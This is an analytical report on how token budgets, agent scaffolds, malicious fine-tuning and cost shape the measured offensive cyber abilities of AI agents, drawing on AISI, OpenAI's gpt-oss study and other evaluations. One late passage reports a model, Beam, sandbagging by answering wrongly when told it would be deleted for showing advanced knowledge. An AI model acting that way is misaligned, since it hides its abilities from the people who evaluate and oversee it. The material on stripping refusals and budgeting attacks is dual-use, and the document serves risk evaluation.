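From the oldest model to the newest, a span of one year for the CTF tasks, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within a model's reach rose by about 49 percentage points. The gains were larger on harder tasks. Estimated reliability on tasks within reach rose by about 22 points.

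Across their benchmarks, the researchers attribute progress mainly to models solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than to efficiency. The cyber tasks fit that description least well because they also show the largest gain in efficiency. The newest model needed roughly a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. That comparison is imperfect because each model solved a different set of tasks, but on the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, the newest still needed about 40% as many. A token budget that once produced one success could now produce two or more, even on tasks that older models could already do.

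In nearly every pair of models, the later one also gained more on the CTF tasks from each tenfold increase in tokens. A low fixed token limit therefore underestimates newer models' abilities more than older models'. However, AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Time horizons change with the budget

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

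In July, AISI repeated the calculation at several token budgets, counting only the successes within each budget. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Progress also appears faster when agents have a larger token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grew 60% faster, it would double about every 2.9 months.

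The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In May, AISI said that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate time horizons. The July estimate uses a statistical method that restrains extreme values, which makes a calculation possible but doesn't make up for the lack of long tasks. More compute still probably has a large effect, because many failures at the lower budget became successes at the higher one.

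A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also found that a larger token budget lengthened the horizon, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts and measured horizons at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. These hours are not comparable with AISI's, but the rates of increase can be compared. Each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by about 70% in the Lyptus study and by about 57% at AISI's frontier.

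Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on software tasks collected by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Both increases that AISI reports start above 30 minutes, so if cyber tasks follow the same pattern, they reflect real gains in the difficulty of the tasks that agents can complete.

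### Why longer tasks need more tokens

One reason for the effect is that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the tokens used with the time a person would need. The relationship follows a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that is twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. This also helps explain why the curves rise smoothly, since each increase in the token budget lets the agent complete slightly longer tasks.

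Tokens cannot be the only constraint. If they were, a budget 20 times larger would extend the time horizon at least 20-fold, but AISI's estimate rose only sevenfold. Some of the shortfall may come from the lack of tasks longer than 12 hours, and some from tasks that an agent can't solve reliably at any budget tested.

Human time is also only a rough guide to how many tokens an individual task needs. With 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The range "The Last Ones" takes a human about 20 hours, roughly twice as long as those tasks, but it needed at least 12 times as many tokens. An evaluator who based the range's token budget on the narrow-task results would probably have set it much too low.

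### Where extra compute adds little

On some benchmarks, scores level off early as the token budget grows. On HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested had stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. The usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro was already large, so most of the gain had come before this increase.

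AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes, as they can when they run code or test an exploit. If so, the lack of gains in medicine is weak evidence against the gains in hacking. The gains may also be smaller against real companies, because an agent in a CTF task learns at once whether a flag is correct, while an intruder in an unfamiliar network may not know for some time whether an action has worked or alerted someone.

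A curve can also flatten because of the test itself. McFadyen and colleagues point out that limits on turns or time, or poor handling of a long record, can stop an agent from using its remaining tokens.

The same problem makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from compute alone. An agent can use 50 million tokens only if its scaffold can condense the record and keep the run going, so every result at that budget depends on the scaffold as well as the compute. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It found that newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the model matters a good deal. The comparison does not measure how much further the same models would go in a better scaffold.

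## How much do prompts, scaffolds and tools add?

Evaluators can measure what a scaffold contributes only if they keep the model the same and change what surrounds it. Several published comparisons do this or come close. With models from 2024 and early 2025, fairly simple changes could double a score or more than double it. With 2026 models, an ordinary coding agent does about as well as most purpose-built attack scaffolds, although a few still beat it. A set-up that suits the model poorly can still make it score well below what it can do.

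### Simple changes on an easy benchmark

Turtayev and colleagues solved 81 of 85 InterCode tasks. Earlier, Google DeepMind had reported 24 of 81 with its Gemini 1.0 model, and the benchmark's creators had reported 40 of 100 with GPT-4. Newer models and extra attempts explain part of that jump. Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in two different agents, which gives a better comparison. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks (51%) in up to ten attempts with a copy of the benchmark's original agent, and 79 (93%) in up to five attempts with the improved agent.

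The changes were modest. The improved agent had 30 turns instead of 10, saw the full record of its work, had common security tools installed, and wrote down its reasoning before each command. To see which parts mattered, the researchers took their best version, in which a stronger model wrote the plan, and changed one thing at a time. Of the changes to the scaffold, the most harmful was to stop requiring answers in a fixed format, which lost 8 of the 81 solved tasks. The fixed format had ensured that the scaffold could read the model's commands. Going back to 10 turns lost four tasks. Removing the extra tools or the planning step lost three each, which could be chance.

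EnIGMA, a more elaborate agent also from 2024, gave the model interactive tools, which are programs that stay open and wait for further input. According to Turtayev and colleagues, it solved 72 of the 100 InterCode tasks. They banned such tools from their own agent, which still scored 81 out of 100 if the 15 tasks they left out count as failures. Interactive tools were therefore not necessary on this benchmark, but the scores don't show how much they help, because the two agents differed in many other ways.

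Some of these successes may also come from memory. The EnIGMA researchers found that in up to 38.4% of its InterCode runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up command output instead of waiting for the real output, and it sometimes produced a flag it had apparently seen in training (recounted in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a large comparison of attack scaffolds by Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Tools for finding memory errors

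Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, showed in 2024 how much a restrictive test can understate a model's abilities. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark tested whether a model, given the source code of a small program, could find an input that would make the program misbehave. The model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. Project Zero's scaffold, Naptime, instead let models browse the code, run short scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check their answers, with up to 16 steps per attempt (Glazunov and Brand, 2024).

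The headline scores rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on tests of more advanced memory errors. Most of the first gain remains under a stricter comparison. When Glazunov and Brand reran the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 in one attempt. With Naptime, the same model scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten.

The tools account for much less of the second gain. The 0.24 came from a different model, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16. Better crash detection raised its score to 0.32 with no change to the prompt or the tools. With the same detection, Naptime scored 0.36 in one attempt, so the tools added 0.04. The tools helped far more over 20 attempts, where the original prompt scored 0.42 and Naptime scored 0.76.

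The benefit also depended on the model. On the buffer-overflow tests, with 20 attempts, Naptime raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.02 to 0.99 but GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 0.19 to 0.21. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use several tools in sequence. Unclear instructions held back another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. It scored 0.26 with Naptime and 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence explaining that the task was to exploit a flaw.

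### Software that carries out the model's plan

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain. Incalmo is a software layer between the model and the network under attack. The model chooses a high-level task, such as scanning part of the network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry it out. Other programs track what the attacker has found and which routes remain open.

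The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five trials on each. A trial succeeded if the model reached at least one important machine or set of data. With a command line and a prompt that an expert helped write, Sonnet 4 succeeded at least once on 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, it succeeded at least once on 37, and in all five trials on 28 of those. A successful attack cost at most $15 in model fees.

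Much of this gain came from the conventional software. When Singer and colleagues removed the high-level tasks, none of ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks in that test. When they kept the tasks but had Sonnet 3.5 carry out all of them itself, it failed on all three networks they tried. The score of 37 therefore shows what an attacker could do with Sonnet 4 and this software together, not that Sonnet 4 already had the skills and needed only a better prompt. The result still matters for a risk envelope because attackers can use conventional software too, although someone has to write it first.

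The same team built the software and the test networks, which had only known flaws and no defenders. It is also unclear how much newer models need this kind of help. In Singer and colleagues' tests, small models with Incalmo did better than large ones with a command line. But *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), which tested eight scenarios from the same benchmark along with other ranges, found that the model was the dominant factor in an attacker's success.

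### Can outsiders find a better configuration?

Evaluators who build only one scaffold may make a mistake that none of them notices. Palisade Research, the AI safety group behind the InterCode study, tried to address this by inviting outsiders to compete. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions from March 2025 in which AI agents played against human teams.

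In the first, which had 20 challenges and a $7,500 prize pool, three outside agents each solved 19. So did Palisade's entry, the coding agent Claude Code with a prompt for such challenges. Palisade's older agent, which had solved 95% of InterCode, solved only 14. One outside team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17, but both agents solved 19. The challenges were too easy to show whether the extra work helped.

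The second competition had 62 challenges. The best outside agent, CAI, solved 20, while Palisade's three entries solved 5, 3 and 2. Petrov and Volkov attribute the gap to the fact that about two thirds of the challenges required contact with an external machine, and Palisade had not designed its set-up for that. The gap might have been larger if the CAI team had not stopped its agents after three hours of a competition that lasted several days (*CAI*, 2025).

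Outsiders clearly found a better configuration in only one of the two competitions, and in that one the evaluator had made a basic error. Crowdsourcing seems most useful for catching such errors. We can't tell from the competitions how much better the outsiders' scaffolds were, because the teams chose their own models. The teams were also self-selected. Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell offensive AI tools, and none accepted, though one came forward on its own.

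### Do stronger models need more than a plain loop?

Peng and colleagues ran the broadest test of cyber scaffolds on a recent model. They tested 13 open-source attack frameworks and two general coding agents that had only simple prompts and ordinary tools, all using the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. Each system attempted 22 web-hacking challenges twice and earned more points for harder ones, up to 130 in total.

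The plain coding agents scored 72 and 69, better than most of the specialised frameworks. Extra tools or knowledge often did not help. One framework did about as well with a reduced set of tools as with the full set. Of six frameworks with a library of hacking knowledge, three improved clearly when the researchers removed it, because the library often returned advice that did not fit the target. One of the three rose from 42 points to 57. Another rose from 83 to 90, well above the plain agents, so a specialised scaffold can still beat a plain one by a good margin. Smaller differences mean little, because solving one hard challenge one more time adds five points.

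Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, found a wider spread. They ran a single mid-level model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks, once per task. The scaffolds solved 15, 15, 10, 10 and 7 tasks. The lowest score came from a version of CAI, the best agent in Palisade's second competition, so a scaffold that does well with one model and test may do badly with another. This version stopped after 100 turns, which may have kept it from solving some tasks. When four of the scaffolds worked in parallel and shared what they found, they solved 19. But they made four attempts at each task instead of one, so it is unclear how much the variety of scaffolds contributed.

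Most of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model and CAI, so they have an interest in scaffolds being valuable. They nevertheless say that they chose a mid-level model because a leading one would have solved the easier tasks with any scaffold, making the differences between scaffolds smaller. That must be true on Cybench, since the leading models of 2026 already solve nearly every task in it.

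RAND's experience also suggests that strong models can succeed without special preparation. People using the language models of 2025 had struggled with RAND's capture-the-flag challenges. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a product anyone could buy, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. Both the model and the way it was used had changed, so the result doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

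Tests on coding and other software tasks have isolated the scaffold more often, and most of them found small differences:

- METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product made a large difference to the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, compared with METR's standard agents.
- Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found success rates within 8 percentage points of each other. The number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times.
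- *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), from November, compared three richer scaffolds with a minimal one on 58 series of coding requests. None of them raised the single-attempt success rate of any of four models, though a sample of that size could miss a gain of several points.

There are exceptions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. One possible reason is that models become used to a particular scaffold during training. *DCAS* (2026) found that every model its researchers had trained further did worse in at least one scaffold it had not been trained with. A plain loop may put some models at a disadvantage, so evaluators should also try the scaffold a model's developer recommends.

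The gain from a better scaffold does seem to be shrinking as models get stronger, but less so when measured as the share of failures removed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on a set of coding tasks, depending on the scaffold, a range of 15.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a range of 4.4 points, but they had fewer failures left to fix. Compared with the worst scaffold, the best one removed about 20% of GPT-4o's failures and about 16% of the Claude models'.

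The cyber evidence is also mixed. The models that Fan and colleagues tested still gained a good deal from rewriting their own scaffolds, at least on targets that an attacker could reset. On short, familiar tasks, a strong model can probably now do most of what it is capable of in a competent plain loop, but it is uncertain how much scaffolds add on long, difficult attacks. Researchers disagree about what such attacks need. Peng and colleagues call memory management a key factor, but *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) added a record of explored targets to two attack scaffolds and concluded that planning may be the bottleneck.

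### Booz Allen's claim about models tested alone

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cyber services, argues that scaffolds still matter a great deal. Its September 2026 report, *The Offensive Frontier*, says that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm had 18 models try to break into a test network and find flaws in software. Each model issued commands one at a time, without a menu of tools or any other scaffolding. Claude Mythos came first with an overall score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. The report says that Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when it had an attack scaffold.

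The report doesn't give that run's score, number of attempts or cost, and it doesn't describe the scaffold. Sonnet's and Mythos's overall scores differ by 67 points, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes the result as closing that gap. But half of each overall score comes from finding software flaws, where Sonnet scored 0 and Mythos 74, and nothing in the report suggests that the scaffold changed this. Sonnet probably caught up only in breaking into the network, where it had scored 27 and Mythos 86.

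The claim is plausible, and Incalmo had a similar documented effect with an older model. But one unscored run is weak evidence for how large the effect is in 2026, and Booz Allen launched the report alongside a product for defending against AI attackers. The starting point was also very bare, and a scaffold will seem to add more to a model with no supporting software than to one in an ordinary coding agent. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), updated in October, covers 30 models and still tests all of them without added scaffolding, so its scores are too low by the firm's own argument.

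### Why the gains cannot be added up

Adding together one gain from each study would give a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve, partly because the studies start from different baselines. The original CyberSecEval 2 prompt did not let the model reason in writing, and some of Naptime's gain came from removing that restriction, which most later agents never had. Singer and colleagues' baseline, by contrast, already had a command line and an expert's prompt.

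Modifications can also overlap. In the Princeton study, prompt refinement added almost nothing to ten plain attempts, probably because simply trying again had already fixed most of the same failures. But two modifications can also achieve more together than the sum of their separate gains. The Naptime results for GPT-4 Turbo show this on the advanced memory-error tests, after Glazunov and Brand had removed an easy unintended solution:

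| | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Extra attempts alone raised the score by 0.06, and so did the tools alone. Using both raised it to 0.55, more than the 0.38 expected from adding the two gains to the starting score. With the original prompt, more attempts soon stopped helping, whereas the tools let the model test a different idea on each attempt.

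Tests on which agents score close to the maximum, such as InterCode and Palisade's first competition, also understate any gain. To learn what a combination of modifications can do, an evaluator has to test that combination on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement.

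## How much does further training add?

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, which changes the model itself and not just the software around it. In the best-documented test, OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as good at hacking as possible, and the model improved slightly at most. Academic researchers report much larger gains from training on security tasks, but they started with models that were worse at working as agents. How much an attacker gains therefore seems to depend on what the model has already learned, and few developers have published tests that measure this gain for their own models.

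### Why testing the released version is not enough

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the potential for misuse by reporting what share of unsafe requests a model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this refusal rate describes only the released version, which attackers can alter. They propose malicious fine-tuning, in which an evaluator trains the model further, as an attacker would, to find out how capable it could become.

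Such training can stop a model from refusing and can also make it better at the task. Attackers can remove refusal training from open-weight models much more easily than from closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A low score from a model that refuses therefore gives little information about its skill. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored higher than human experts.

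Attackers don't need to do this work themselves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, and the developer cannot recall the original. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. It treats ordinary tests of a released model as a lower bound and calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight releases.

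### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and the ability to collect data on harmful skills. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could spend at least a million dollars on computing, more than 25,000 times the Princeton study's budget. The researchers don't report what their own training cost.

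The researchers trained a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model practised on 264 CTF tasks at high-school, college and unclassified levels. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept a set of professional-level CTF tasks for the final test.

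They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. They gave the agent a command line, common security tools and a web browser, but blocked websites that contained solutions. They saw no cheating through the browser.

For the cyber tests, the only outside comparison was OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged well below its "High" capability threshold. The study therefore doesn't show whether the trained gpt-oss was better at hacking than other open-weight models available at the time.

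### What the training added

Training appeared to raise the score on the professional CTF tasks slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on these tasks, with twelve attempts allowed per task.

No model completed any of the cyber ranges without help. OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether hints helped. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero unless they received hints, while the model card states that none solved a scenario even with hints. In either case, the unaided tests were too hard to show a small effect of training. OpenAI ran each scenario 30 times, and 30 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

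Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of the browser. Neither helped much in hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused in the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found useful information only 4% of the time.

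In most of the remaining failures, the agent wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, guessed at answers or gave up on promising approaches too early. These failures had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that further training on security tasks did little to fix these problems.

They also tried supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate successful runs by a stronger internal model. In another experiment, the agent proposed several possible next steps and chose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

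The finding on scaffolds is narrow because it concerns a small change, choosing among proposed steps. The researchers did not try anything like Incalmo, in which conventional programs carry out the model's plan. They acknowledge that more elaborate scaffolds or specialised security software might have helped. They also call their training data small and uneven, with many cryptography tasks but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

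The study is good evidence that a very capable team could not easily make gpt-oss much better at hacking by training it on a few hundred puzzles, but weaker evidence of the limit on what any attacker could achieve. OpenAI was also testing a model it planned to release, and the results contributed to its decision to release it, so an outside team with the same resources might have searched harder for a method that worked.

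### Hundreds of attempts

An attacker who gains little from training can still let the agent try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional tasks at least once. They fitted this formula to its scores:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α describes how similar repeated attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the agent tends to repeat its mistakes and each extra attempt helps less. For example, an agent with a 30% success rate would need four attempts to reach 75% if α were 1, but about 15 if α were 0.5.

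The estimate for gpt-oss was 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many when using their own computers to search open-source code for flaws. So many failures against a live system would probably expose the attacker.

The estimate is rough, and it may be too low because the formula assumes that the success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. But a model may be unable to solve some tasks however often it tries, as seemed to be the case in the CyberEvolver experiments, so gpt-oss might never reach 75% this way.

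### Larger gains for models with less training

The academic results look very different. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, trained several open-weight models on 9,464 example runs of security tasks. The same group used only 486 runs in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). Both studies tested the models on 323 tasks from InterCode, NYU CTF and Cybench, and both include Alibaba's Qwen3 models in three sizes. The number in each model's name gives its size in billions of parameters:

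| Model | Tasks solved before training | After 486 runs (CTF-Dojo) | After 9,464 runs (Cyber-Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Training the largest model on the smaller data set raised the number of tasks it solved from 71 to 103. Training it on the bigger set instead, with about 20 times as many examples, raised the number only to 108. The two smaller models benefited more from the extra data. The researchers produced and checked the runs in the two sets differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples.

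Much of the gain came on easy tasks. Training on the bigger data set raised the share of InterCode tasks that Qwen3-32B solved from 66% to 82%. On the 40 professional-level tasks in Cybench, the number solved rose from two to seven, which is a large relative gain but only five more tasks.

These models probably gained more than gpt-oss because they had less relevant training beforehand. Zhuo and colleagues describe most open models of the time as poor at planning over many steps and using tools. After training, their agents were better at reading messy output and got stuck less often. OpenAI had already taught gpt-oss much of this before its experiment began. Model size does not explain the difference, since the largest model in the CTF-Dojo study gained 9.9 percentage points and the two smaller ones gained 5.6 each.

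One result in *Cyber-Zero* supports this explanation. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a small model specialised in repairing software, solved none of the 323 tasks before training and 16.7% of them afterwards. Another model of the same size solved 34% of the InterCode tasks, the high-school puzzles among the 323, without any such training. SWE-agent-LM's failure to solve any of these puzzles therefore suggests that it could not work properly in the scaffold, and some of its gain probably came from learning to do so.

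Different scoring methods may also have widened the contrast. Zhuo and colleagues report single-attempt scores, while OpenAI's scores allow twelve attempts. If training raises an agent's success rate on a task from 30% to 60% per attempt, its pass@1 rises by 30 percentage points, but its pass@12 rises only from about 99% to almost 100%. OpenAI's training could therefore have made gpt-oss more reliable without raising its reported score much, and that reliability would matter to an attacker who has only one chance.

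Training on security tasks does not guarantee a gain even for weaker models, as the mixed results of the Princeton study and *unix-ctf* show.

It is unclear whether the small gain for gpt-oss would hold for the open-weight models of 2026, which are much stronger agents. Amazon (2026) reports that its open-weight model Ergo scored 74.2% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, slightly above OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%. If weak general skills held gpt-oss back, a stronger model might gain more from security training, but it might also have less left to learn. Only a test on such a model could show which effect is larger.

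### Which developers test modified versions?

Adversarial fine-tuning tests are rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. It also notes that evaluators have no agreed set of modifications to test. Even ordinary fine-tuning involves many choices, so two evaluators could both claim to have tested the worst case and get different results.

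Several more open-weight models have come out since. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss model released in October, describes a partial test. The model's developers ran their misuse tests on both the versions they planned to release and versions with the refusals removed. For offensive cyber skills, they gave the security firm Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland access to the planned release versions. Testing a model with its refusals removed shows what it can already do, but not how much it could improve with training on security tasks.

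The American company Reflection released Beam in November and suggests using it as a base for fine-tuning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers cyber results only for the model as Reflection trained it, not for a version deliberately trained for hacking. In Irregular's own tests, Beam's average success rates ranged from 43% to 60% across categories of individual tasks, but it completed none of the longer attack scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam "in its tested form" did not materially change the cyber threat. That conclusion may not apply to a version that an attacker has trained further.

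Testing a fine-tuned version would be particularly informative for Beam, because Reflection removed operational hacking material from the training data and trained the model to refuse cyber misuse. An attacker could try to restore that material through fine-tuning. The attempt might fail, since Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched afterwards. Reflection's published results don't show whether Beam would resist it.

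Refusals may also have lowered Beam's score. In Reflection's tests on 50 challenges from Irregular, most models solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy ones. Beam solved only nine, yet it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. Testing a version without refusal training would show whether Beam lacked the skill for the easy challenges or refused to attempt some of them.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more cautiously. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their account doesn't mention a maliciously fine-tuned version, though the same framework recommends testing one. Moonshot AI, Mistral and Amazon may have run such tests on Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo, so the practice could be more common than these examples suggest.

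### Light training as a check for hidden ability

Evaluators also fine-tune models lightly to find out whether they can already do more than their scores indicate. A few examples are usually too little to teach a complex skill, so if a model's score jumps after such training, the model probably had most of the skill already and the ordinary test missed it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites work in which training on a few examples, together with more reasoning, raised a model's scores well above its advertised level.

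A test can miss an ability because the model refuses, misunderstands the task or is unused to the required format. A model may also do badly on purpose (sandbagging). Reflection tested for sandbagging by telling models they would be deleted if they showed advanced knowledge. Beam then gave wrong answers often enough for the researchers to study the behaviour. A second AI system monitoring Beam could detect the sandbagging with high accuracy. The experiment did not involve hacking, but it shows why evaluators may not want to assume that a low score reflects a model's full ability.

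A large jump in performance after further training is good evidence of hidden ability, but no jump may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong examples or trained the model badly. Heavy training makes a jump harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a new skill. The source of the skill matters to an attacker only because it affects the cost. Bringing out a skill that the model already has should take much less data and computing than teaching it a new one.

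## What can different attackers afford?

The modifications that researchers have priced cost from about a dollar to perhaps more than a million dollars, and most are near the bottom of that range. For a few hundred dollars, an attacker can pay for long runs, repeated attempts and a scaffold that somebody else has written. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, are much harder to get. Lack of access to these models now seems to limit attackers more than the price of computing does, at least for the most difficult attacks.

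### The price of a long attempt

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid around $10 for an average attempt at one of its cyber tasks and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular, which set its limit at 1,000 turns, paid under $1 on average for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones. A few of the hardest cost nearly $100 per attempt.

Evaluators have to pay for many tasks and several attempts at each. At AISI's average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. An attacker could spend the same money on 355 attempts at a single target.

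### Cost per success

Even when each attempt is cheap, a success can be expensive if almost all attempts fail. Irregular therefore proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

When AISI and Irregular plotted this cost against the budget for each attempt, they found a U-shaped curve. With a very low budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so nearly all the money is wasted. A higher budget lets more attempts succeed, which lowers the cost. Past some point the cost rises again, because the extra tokens mostly go to agents that have already made a fatal error or face a problem they can't solve.

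Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, at a price of 20 cents per million tokens. Five attempts succeed, after 8, 9, 10, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the other five fail.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Tokens used in all ten attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 1 | 80 million | $16.00 |
| 12 million | 4 | 111 million | $5.55 |
| 40 million | 5 | 279 million | $11.16 |
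| 50 million | 5 | 329 million | $13.16 |

An attacker with many similar targets would do best to stop at 12 million tokens and move on to the next one. AISI suggests that evaluators also look for the lowest point of the curve, to avoid overspending. But a test that stopped there would miss the success at 40 million tokens, so the lowest point is a good guide to what an attack costs but not to whether it is possible.

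Cost per success can also mislead when it is averaged over many tasks. AISI's example model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At 85 cents per million tokens, an attempt that uses its whole budget costs $1.70 or $42.50, so the cost per success is $34 or about $142. The short attempts cost about a quarter as much per success, but most of their successes probably come from easier tasks. Repeating them would never complete "The Last Ones", which needs a much longer run. Cost per success is most useful for one task or a group of very similar ones.

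Spending more can also lower the cost of each result. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which teams of agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 tokens each. Agents that shared information found 266 using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 each. At 85 cents per million tokens, those 27 million would cost about $23, although Johnson writes that few people or organisations could afford such research. The real bill may have been much higher if the count covers only the tokens that the models wrote, which cost more than those they read.

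### Cheaper models, a few months behind

The choice of model can change the price far more than the token limit does. In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and found that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

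How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

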